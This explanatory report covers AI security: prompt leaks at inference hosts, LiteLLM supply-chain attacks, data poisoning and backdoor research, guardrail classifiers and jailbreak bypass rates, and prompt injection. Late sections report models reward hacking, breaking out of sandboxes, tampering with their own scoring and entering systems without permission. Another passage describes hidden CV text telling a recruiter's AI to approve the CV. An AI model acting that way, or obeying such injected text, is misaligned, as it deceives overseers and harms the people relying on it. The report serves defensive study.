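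Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers that their names, addresses, birth dates and driving licence numbers were stolen, according to Inc. Russia. Uber confirmed that the data came through Fireworks, which had access to some of its records. The drivers may never have heard of Fireworks, and their birth dates can't be replaced the way a key can.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, had given its supplier Fireworks an access key. According to Cursor's statement of 13 November, the attacker stole this key from Fireworks, found other credentials in the information it exposed, and used them to publish a malicious extension for Cursor's users. Cursor notified customers on 30 October and says it blocked the last activity it found on 1 November. The attack would probably have ended with the theft of the key if the key had given access only to what Fireworks needed and no other credentials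 had been stored within its reach.

A supplier breach at OpenAI a year earlier had milder consequences. Mixpanel, an analytics firm, lost names, email addresses and approximate locations of people who used OpenAI's developer platform, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*. The data could help someone write a convincing fake email but contained no passwords or keys that would open another system directly. A company choosing a supplier should therefore ask which keys the supplier will hold as well as which data.

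### Two million marked prompts

Notion learned of the theft from Fireworks. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, looked for thefts that nobody had reported. Between July and November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services and hid unique secrets, known as canaries, in them. The canaries were web addresses and credentials that no legitimate system had a reason to use. Some of the canaries were working Amazon cloud keys for empty accounts, where Dragos could log every action, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*.

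UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that each secret went into a single request to a single provider. If someone later used the secret, Dragos could look up the prompt, model, router and privacy setting. Reuse proves that a person or program outside Dragos obtained the secret from that prompt or a copy of it, but doesn't by itself show who did or which company along the route lost the data. To narrow this down, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and noted which routes led to reuse. His team also traced about 2,000 routes, several hundred of which included a system it could not identify.

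The kind of reuse also matters, because a security scanner might automatically open a web address to check whether it is dangerous, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for logging in to a stranger's cloud account. At three hosts, attackers used the cloud keys, sometimes within hours. They searched the accounts for files and passwords, tried to switch on paid AI models and added their own users so they could return. None of the hosts knew of the theft until Dragos told them.

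The largest of these thefts involved a couple of hundred keys that Dragos had sent to one host during a few short windows in late October. The attackers took every request that Dragos sent in those windows, including some that the host had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers copied requests as they entered the host's system. This is unconfirmed but fits the evidence well, because a rejected request would never have reached the engine. A retention setting does not protect against copying at that point. At the other two hosts, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR mark.

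Other people read prompts without breaking into any system. On an open marketplace that Dragos does not name, where anyone can resell access to models, some sellers offered the lowest price, turned on request logging and collected what customers sent. One person on a home connection in France took the passwords from two prompts and typed them into Dragos's test servers by hand.

The third finding was that systems at a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos also does not name, opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models, and in about two-thirds of those marked for zero data retention or no data collection. Some prompts had gone to American hosts that resold the lab's models. One address appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent it, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

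The experiment doesn't show how common such leaks are across all providers, because Dragos tested popular services and not a random sample. A thief who copies a prompt but never tries the key leaves no trace, so three breached hosts is a minimum, and a provider without any reuse isn't proven safe. Dividing the 200 or so keys by two million prompts is misleading, because it gives 0.01% when the share at the affected host during the theft was 100%. Real customers' requests went through the same systems at the same time, and Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

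### How OpenRouter and the hosts responded

On 22 November, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three hosts and notified potentially affected customers. The company also withdrew the ZDR label from 125 endpoints (entry points for particular models at particular hosts), some only as a precaution. It says the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is adapting Dragos's method for regular use and checking whether hosts forward requests to third parties.

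The names of the three hosts that OpenRouter removed remain unconfirmed. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* lists them as Together AI, Phala and Novita, as does IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*, which relays the security news site BleepingComputer. OpenRouter's statement lists incident notices from these three companies but doesn't say that it removed them, a distinction that Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* also makes. OpenRouter had still not named the three by 1 December, according to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Some journalists may have mistaken the list of notices for a list of removals.

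The hosts' own explanations, which ENTER.CO and the anoni.net community summarize, have little in common. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* adds that the outsider in the Together AI case then tested secrets found in the prompts.

| Company | What it reported | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored prompt samples | Prompts from June and July 2026 |
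| Phala | An intruder took over a server that processed requests for a DeepSeek model and obtained application credentials | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A wrong routing setting sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service | 28 May to 11 November |
| MiniMax | Its security monitoring copied web addresses from forwarded requests into logs and opened some of them | Switched off on the routes it has confirmed |

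Each case calls for a different control. Together AI could have reduced its loss by deleting the samples sooner, whereas Novita needed to test where its requests were going. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, says that it recorded only web and network addresses and found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties. Its notice fits what Dragos observed at the unnamed lab. KBY Technologies takes the address in the workplace chat as evidence that someone there had a stored copy of the full prompt. If the lab was MiniMax, however, an employee could have copied the address from the security log. Storing the address would still break the promise of ZDR, but less seriously than storing the full prompt.

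Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, withdrew its models from OpenRouter while it completes security tests. It advises customers who used the affected models to treat every secret they sent as exposed.

Customers can also protect themselves. OpenRouter has a setting that sends requests only to zero-data-retention (ZDR) endpoints and another that excludes hosts that may store data. Opting out of training doesn't exclude hosts that keep prompts. These settings depend on the hosts' honesty, so Dragos recommends choosing hosts individually, planting one's own canaries and filtering secrets out of prompts before sending them. A filter can catch keys in known formats but not a confidential plan written in ordinary English. Running an open model in-house avoids outside hosts. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, though Dragos thinks that for most teams, self-hosting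 makes sense only for their most sensitive work.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing lets customers check part of a host's promise instead of trusting it. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. A server administrator, or an intruder with administrator rights, can copy that memory but gets only encrypted data. Nvidia added a matching mode to its GPUs with the H100. In this mode, the GPU blocks outside access to its memory and encrypts the data it exchanges with the main processor. The H100 doesn't encrypt the data in its own memory chips, which sit inside the same sealed package as the GPU chip.

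The customer also needs to know what is running inside. This is the purpose of attestation, in which the hardware vouches for the software it has loaded. The process has several steps:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte.
2. The customer's program sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
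3. The chip returns a report with the random number, the fingerprint and a fresh encryption key created inside the protected machine. It signs the report with a secret key that is traceable to the manufacturer.
4. The customer's program checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a published version of the software. The GPU supplies a similar report about itself.
5. If everything matches, the program encrypts the prompt so that only the protected machine can read it.

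A customer can then verify that a particular version of the software is running on genuine hardware. To learn whether that version stores prompts, someone has to read its source code and confirm that the code produces the same fingerprint. Attestation also doesn't detect bugs. If an engine has a flaw like the one an attacker exploited at NEAR AI, the report still correctly confirms that the flawed engine is running.

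If the host decrypts prompts at its gateway before passing them to a protected engine, an attacker at the gateway can still read them. In the October theft that Dragos traced to a host's gateway, protected hardware would have helped only if customers had encrypted their prompts all the way to the engine. A router that needs to read a prompt, for example to choose a suitable model, exposes it in the same way unless the router also runs in protected hardware.

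Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured the loss of speed on H100 GPUs in 2024 and found it was less than 7% for most typical language-model requests and almost zero for large models with long inputs. Most of the slowdown came from moving data between the main processor and the GPU. Some of the researchers worked at Phala, which sells confidential computing, so independent measurements would be useful. Operators also have to publish a new fingerprint with every update, and their engineers can't simply inspect the system when something goes wrong. Anthropic's privacy rules similarly slowed its repairs in 2025.

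The best-known weakness is physical access. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix presented TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device built for less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The processors encrypted the same data at the same memory address identically each time, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign false reports that make an unprotected machine appear genuine, so that a customer sends prompts to it. Intel and AMD exclude such physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to stop. The technology therefore protects better against a remote intruder than against a dishonest data-centre operator.

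ENTER.CO reports that the intruder at Phala obtained application credentials from the affected virtual machines, but it does not report whether those machines ran in attested hardware. If they did not, the breach is no evidence against the technology, and the lesson for customers is to check the attestation of each model they use rather than rely on the provider's reputation. If they did, the intruder may have entered through the software inside the protected machine. Memory encryption offers no defence there, because the processor decrypts the data for whatever program is running. Phala calls its own report of the breach preliminary.

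## How are the software, data and model files used in training kept free of tampering?

An attacker who can't break into a developer's network can sometimes get the developer to download a tampered software update or dataset. Security engineers call this a supply-chain attack. In October 2026, for example, victims installed a malicious release of LiteLLM themselves. Training is vulnerable to the same kind of attack because a run uses software, data and often whole models made by strangers.

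| What a training run takes in | How a harmful change gets in | Main controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software packages (ready-made code) | Someone steals the right to publish a package, or publishes one under a similar name | Pinned versions with hashes, a waiting period, provenance records |
| Container images | A bad package goes into the image, or someone points a familiar label at another image | Choosing images by hash instead of label, signatures, isolated builds |
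| Datasets | Someone alters web pages that a crawler will collect, or adds examples to a shared collection | Records of sources, hashes, filtering |
| Base models (finished models that a developer trains further) | The file runs code when loaded, or the weights contain a hidden behaviour | Data-only file formats, hashes and signatures, tests for backdoors |
| Reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) | The author makes a mistake, or deliberately rewards the wrong thing | Review before use, monitoring during training |

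### Pinned versions, waiting periods and build records

Most AI developers write in Python and download packages from the public index PyPI. By default, the installer fetches the newest version of a package and of any others it needs. Developers can instead pin a package to an exact version. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends a lock file, which also lists a hash of every package file, so that the installer rejects a different file under the same version number. Pinning alone would not have protected developers if an attacker had used a stolen publishing token to add a new file to an old, trusted release. PyPI knew of no such attack. It now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a July 2026 announcement that the software developer Willison quotes.

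Pinning protects a developer only until the next update. A waiting period covers the update itself, because the installer ignores anything published in, for example, the last three days. This gives security scanners time to find malware before developers install it. In October 2026, several security companies spotted the bad LiteLLM release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). If such scanners keep working, the delay doesn't depend on other people installing the malware first, as it partly did in March 2026, when a user whose computer malfunctioned raised the alarm about an earlier LiteLLM compromise. The main drawback is that urgent fixes also arrive late, so PyPI advises developers to let security updates through without the delay. Even without that exception, three days is within the 7 days that RAND allows for updating staff devices at SL2.

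Publishers also need to protect their build systems, which turn source code into packages or container images and often have access to the credentials for publishing them. In an isolated build, each job runs in a fresh environment that holds only what the job needs, so a malicious testing tool has no access to the publishing credentials. The build system can also produce a provenance record, a signed statement of the source code and build process used to create a file.

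### What a hash and a signature prove

Checking a signed file takes five steps:

1. The publisher calculates the file's hash. SHA-256, a common method, gives a 256-bit number whatever the size of the file.
2. The publisher signs the hash with a private key that nobody else should have.
3. The user downloads the file and the signature, and gets the matching public key from a source they already trust.
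4. The user's computer calculates the hash of the downloaded file.
5. It uses the public key to check that the signature belongs to that hash. The check fails if a single bit of the file has changed or if someone signed with another key.

A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the hash was computed from. If the user copied both from the same website, an attacker who controlled the site could have replaced both. But the attacker couldn't forge the publisher's signature without the private key. A valid signature therefore shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed and that someone able to use the publisher's key signed it.

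A valid signature does not show that a file is harmless, because the calculation works the same way on malware. It also does not show whether the publisher read the file or meant to sign it.

Secure signatures depend on sound mathematics as well as careful handling of keys. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, point out that much software signing relies on a method called RSA. Anyone who could break RSA could forge signatures without access to the publisher's systems. The article repeats rumours of such a breakthrough but gives no evidence that it has happened.

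### LiteLLM, compromised twice in 2026

The first LiteLLM compromise began with Trivy, a program that searches software for vulnerabilities. A criminal group called TeamPCP took over Trivy on 19 March, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). Trivy's maker, Aqua, had taken several days to replace its credentials after an earlier incident, so an attacker who still had one valid credential could have used it to copy the new ones. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build system and believes that the attackers got its publishing credentials there.

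On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing the project's build process. The code collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that one version crashed inside the code editor Cursor, which led researcher Callum McMahon to the malware. Neither version had a matching release in LiteLLM's public code repository, so comparing PyPI with the repository would also have exposed them.

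PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it blocked the files. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for only about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because it runs the index. PyPI estimates from the download rate that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version rather than a pinned one. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its makers had pinned its dependencies.

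The company behind LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes isolated environments for tests and security scans, a separate repository for releases, signed container images, and short-lived publishing credentials in place of permanent ones. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, only an account tied to one laptop in the office could approve a release.

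Seven months later, attackers got past all of these controls. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second break-in to the master key exposed in May, which staff had quickly removed from public view but never revoked. On 10 October, someone used the key to enter an internal platform for AI agents and took the project owner's GitHub token, which the agents used to propose code changes. The token gave full control of every repository and bypassed two-factor login, because GitHub treats such a token as proof that its holder has already logged in.

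The attackers used this access to steal tokens from two more engineers. They tried to make the release process take its code from a malicious repository, but couldn't get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. On 21 October, they started the release with one token and approved it with another. The office laptop rule should have stopped this, but LiteLLM had relaxed it earlier that week to publish bug fixes more often, so any two engineers could release a version together. Jensen and Wang admit that the owner's token would have let the attackers remove the rule anyway. RAND's 24-hour waiting period, meant to stop an intruder who controls two people's accounts, might have helped, but only if the owner's token could not cancel it.

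The malicious version came out of the company's own process with a valid signature, so checking the signature on a container image would only have confirmed that LiteLLM's system had produced it. Two other checks could have revealed the tampering. The image's build record gave its source as Berri-AI/litellm, while the real repository is BerriAI/litellm, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A program that compares the record with the expected name would catch the extra hyphen, which a person might overlook. Comparing the PyPI package with the public source code could also have revealed three files that were only in the package, as @IT's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026) reports.

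The package was available from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The container images stayed up until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. During that time the label "latest" pointed to a malicious image. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The number of victims is probably smaller, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. The malware ran whenever Python started, so even checking for it with Python's installer triggered it. Victims had to delete its files by other means or rebuild the machine, and then replace every credential the machine could reach. Attackers were trying stolen Amazon keys on AI models within hours.

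A three-day waiting period would have lasted much longer than either attack. GMO Flatt Security, which sells a service with such a delay, says none of its users were harmed in October, and this vendor's claim fits the times on PyPI. LiteLLM's later switch to signing without a stored key, announced in November, removes one thing to steal, but the October attackers didn't need to steal a signing key because they could use the whole release process. Relying on fewer packages also helps. When attackers published a malicious version of the AI company Mistral's Python package in May 2026, LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service without that package.

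### Model files that run code

The pickle format, which exposed several inference engines to attack over their network connections, is also commonly used to store model weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a simple machine inside Python. Most of the instructions store values, but one kind calls a function named in the file, with inputs the file also supplies. The format allows this because some objects can only be rebuilt by running a function. Ordinary model files use these calls to assemble arrays of numbers, but a malicious file can use them to run commands on the computer. The commands run during loading, before anyone can test how the model behaves.

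Safetensors files contain no instructions. Each file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header, which lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, and then the numbers themselves. The loader reads the list and copies the numbers into memory without calling any function named in the file. A bug in the loader could still let a file run code, but Trail of Bits examined the format's software in 2023 and found no critical flaw that would allow this.

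Older pickle files are still in use, so developers have tried to make them safer to load. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, the training library PyTorch has by default let pickles call only approved functions. An earlier version of this restricted mode had a flaw that let malicious files run code anyway. Scanners that search for dangerous function names are less dependable. In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, that the site's scanner had not flagged. Converting the weights to Safetensors avoids the problem if the conversion, which requires opening the pickle once, is done on an isolated machine. Some models also come with their own Python code, and a safe weights file doesn't protect users who agree to run that code.

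A Safetensors file can still hold weights that someone has altered. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited an open model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, and uploaded it under the original developer's name with one letter missing. The model answered other questions normally and did about as well as the original on a standard test. A signature check against the real developer's key would have exposed the copy, but it would not have caught the change if the developer had made it.

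### The experiment with 250 documents

Training data is harder to protect because much of it comes from web pages that anybody can write. Large image datasets are often lists of links, and the owner of a linked site can change the picture after the list is published. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, calculated that buying expired web addresses for $60 would have given them control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. Including a hash of each image in the list would let downloaders detect a changed picture, but the check would also reject images that a site had only resized.

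Until recently, many researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

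The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each document consisted of the beginning of a normal text, a short trigger phrase and random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, including repeated runs and extra runs that used half or double the usual amount of text. They then gave the models ordinary passages with and without the trigger and measured how random the continuations were.

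A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every model size. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A plausible explanation is that the trigger appears nowhere else, so the model learns almost nothing about it from the clean text, however much there is.

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and does limited harm. The researchers did not know whether the pattern would hold for much larger models or for more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code on command. Some of their backdoors also weakened with further training on clean data. An attacker's bigger difficulty may be getting 250 chosen documents into the training set, since developers discard much of the data they collect.

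In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter far more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found this when they taught Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. *The "Sure" Trap* (2025) reports the same kind of backdoor in models with 1 to 8 billion weights after tens of poisoned examples. The answers in those examples contained nothing harmful, so a filter for dangerous text would not have caught them.

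### Filters and backdoor detectors

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, a filter has to be extremely thorough. A filter that removes 99% of 25,000 planted documents still leaves 250. Filters can easily remove text that looks wrong, including the random tokens in the experiment, and removing near-duplicates makes it harder to plant documents in bulk.

Subtly poisoned data is harder to filter out. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes fine-tuning data, written by a model with a particular attitude, which passed the attitude on to other models even though none of the text stated it. The attack got past filters whose designers knew how it worked, and it still worked after another model rewrote every example. It affected several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. This is strong evidence against relying on data filters alone, although it concerns fine-tuning, where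 an attacker may control much of the data, rather than training on trillions of words from the web.

Developers can also check the finished model for backdoors. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it could predict almost perfectly when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, using a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. Its researchers had built those backdoors themselves, and one that arose naturally or was better hidden might look different. Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) presents a scanner that works even when the trigger is not known in advance. Backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to repeat parts of them, then tests candidate triggers for their effects inside the model. It requires access to the weights and works best when the trigger always leads to the same output.

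No scanner can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical number of queries will reveal. The proof concerns a dishonest trainer, who has far more control than someone who controls only a few web pages, so it matters most for a base model from an untrusted source. For such a model, knowing who trained it is more useful than a clean scan. Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* notes that ordinary access controls and encryption don't solve data poisoning either. Poisoned data arrives by a route that the developer has opened on purpose. Records of where each document came from at least let a developer remove a bad source before the next training run.

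### Defective environments without an attacker

Training can also go wrong when no file has been tampered with. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the scoring program has a loophole, the model learns to exploit it instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how such faults accumulated. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added many disclaimers to increase a reward meant for honesty. By spring, staff were producing training environments faster than they could check them. Anthropic also found that some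 runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software, set a common specification for tasks and rewards, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix and put them back only after repair. The faults ranged from exploitable scoring to tasks that didn't work, so the figure doesn't measure how much harmful training occurred.

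To see how much damage such faults could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments with known loopholes. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. The comparison is good evidence that reward hacking can lead to wider misconduct. But it exaggerates the danger of a normal training run, because Anthropic chose only faulty environments and, in the tests, another language model invented the results of every action.

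Anthropic suspects, but has not shown, that remaining defects contributed to incidents in which its models entered real computer systems without permission. Automated monitors had correctly flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer. The company is now making flags harder to dismiss.

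## How well do filters on prompts and answers work?

Most of the controls described so far are aimed at intruders. Filters deal with customers who have valid keys but ask for something the developer doesn't want the model to provide, such as help with a chemical weapon. Developers train their models to refuse these requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer anyway. A guardrail classifier adds a second check. This program, often itself a language model, scores how likely prompts and answers are to be harmful.

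### Building and placing a classifier

A classifier learns from labelled examples of forbidden and allowed text. Real requests for weapons help are rare, so Anthropic has a model write most of the examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English that names forbidden topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless topics close to them, such as school chemistry. Without the harmless topics, the classifier would block far too much. A model without safety training writes questions and answers on every topic. Other programs then translate and rephrase them and add known jailbreak methods, so that the classifier is trained on the same request in many forms.

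The finished system works in four steps:

1. An input classifier scores the prompt.
2. If the prompt passes, the model starts to answer. After every token, an output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful.
3. The system compares each score with a threshold.
4. If a score is above the threshold, the system blocks the exchange, sends it to a stronger and more expensive check, or lets it continue and alerts the staff.

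A filter with a lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic tried many combinations of thresholds and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms under fixed limits. Alerts alone are a poor defence against dangerous instructions, because nobody can take back an answer once the user has read it. They are more useful against harm that builds up over many requests, such as distillation.

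### What Anthropic measured

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems whose results are easily confused. The first was a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a success. About 183 actively participated, together spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it useless as a product.

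The second system, which covered only chemical weapons, was practical. It refused 0.38 percentage points more of the ordinary traffic than the model did without classifiers, and it used 23.7% more compute. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds not in its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. But software generated those attempts, and nobody spent thousands of hours attacking this version. Attackers who adapt to a filter usually get past it more often than a fixed list of attacks does. The refusal figure is also rough, because it represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

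The prototype test also revealed a bug in the software around the classifier. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had correctly flagged the answers. The service had kept sending up to 128 tokens after each flag.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system. The old output classifier checked only the answer, which can look harmless without the question. The new "exchange classifier" checks both. This takes more compute, so the final version begins with a much lighter check called a linear probe. While a model computes an answer, it produces many intermediate numbers, known as activations. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The model has to calculate the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute.

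If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange classifier also examines the conversation. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe can be oversensitive because it only sends conversations to the classifier and can't refuse a request by itself. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

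| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

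A serious bypass is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Together, the three newer systems had 8 serious bypasses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older design's rate, so the improvement is probably real. The order among the three is much less certain, because it depends on one or two bypasses and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests. Experts working outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

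A successful bypass may still give the attacker a worse model. Cunningham and colleagues tried two ways of evading the older filters on Claude Opus 4. Its score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that lower the model's performance less.

### OpenAI's safeguards for Astra

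GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first model OpenAI rates as "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity or biology. If it does, a slower model trained to reason about the rules decides whether to block the answer. In higher-risk uses, a classifier also monitors Astra's activations and can pause an answer partway through while a separate check examines it.

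OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the model's own refusals, so the figure is weak evidence about the filters and isn't comparable with Anthropic's 95%. Four outside firms attacked the model and filters together and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write exploits, and the company then added protections against them. Those searches could use Astra's private reasoning and the internal safety rules, which ordinary attackers can't see.

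SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested how often AI systems refuse harmful biology requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, almost five times GPT-5.6 Sol's 1%.

### Why most alarms are false

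Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It flags 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, even though the filter classifies about 99.9% of all requests correctly. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem because it comes from how rare harmful requests are.

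In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

share of flags that are correct = (*h* × *d*) / (*h* × *d* + (1 − *h*) × *f*)

When *h* is tiny, reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags much more than improving detection does. A filter with perfect detection would still produce only 100 correct flags among 10,100, or about 1%. A filter with the original detection rate and a tenth of the false alarms would produce 95 correct flags among about 1,095, or nearly 9%.

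Automatic blocking can work under these conditions, since only one harmless request in a thousand is refused. Punishing users automatically would not work, because if every flag came from a different account and the company closed them all, it would lock out about 105 innocent customers for each person who had asked for something harmful. Having people review every flag is also impractical, since 10,095 flags at five minutes each would take about 840 hours.

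A second check makes review manageable. If it keeps 95% of the correct flags and clears 99% of the false ones, about 90 harmful and 100 harmless requests remain, which one person can read in two days. This requires the second check to make different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and classifier agreed less often about jailbreak attempts than two ordinary classifiers did, which helps explain why the combination worked well. Both checks may still flag a chemist's legitimate question.

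Account histories provide more evidence. If a filter has a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, an attacker will set off an average of 19 alarms before an attempt succeeds. OpenAI therefore examines accounts whose behaviour reaches certain risk thresholds, and may restrict or ban them. But a security researcher can also trigger many alarms, and an attacker can spread attempts over many accounts.

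### Prompt injection

Harmful instructions can also come from someone other than the user. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, the centre's technical director David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's AI system to approve the CV.

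The title refers to an older attack on databases, in which someone types a command into a form that asks for something else, such as a name. Programmers can prevent it by sending the program's own command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model, however, receives its operator's instructions and the applicant's CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the CV as data and train the model to ignore commands in it, but this only makes the model less likely to obey them. Filters can't reliably catch such commands either, because attackers can phrase them in endless ways and many harmless documents also contain instructions.

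*AutoDojo* (2026) shows how much such a filter can reduce an agent's usefulness. Its test used an agent based on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which already resisted more than 90% of a fixed set of injections. A filter called PIGuard reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. When the attacks were adapted to the filter, 8.2% succeeded.

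Better training helps without this loss, but some attacks still succeed. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 selected injections. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can plant text on many web pages can easily make 15 attempts.

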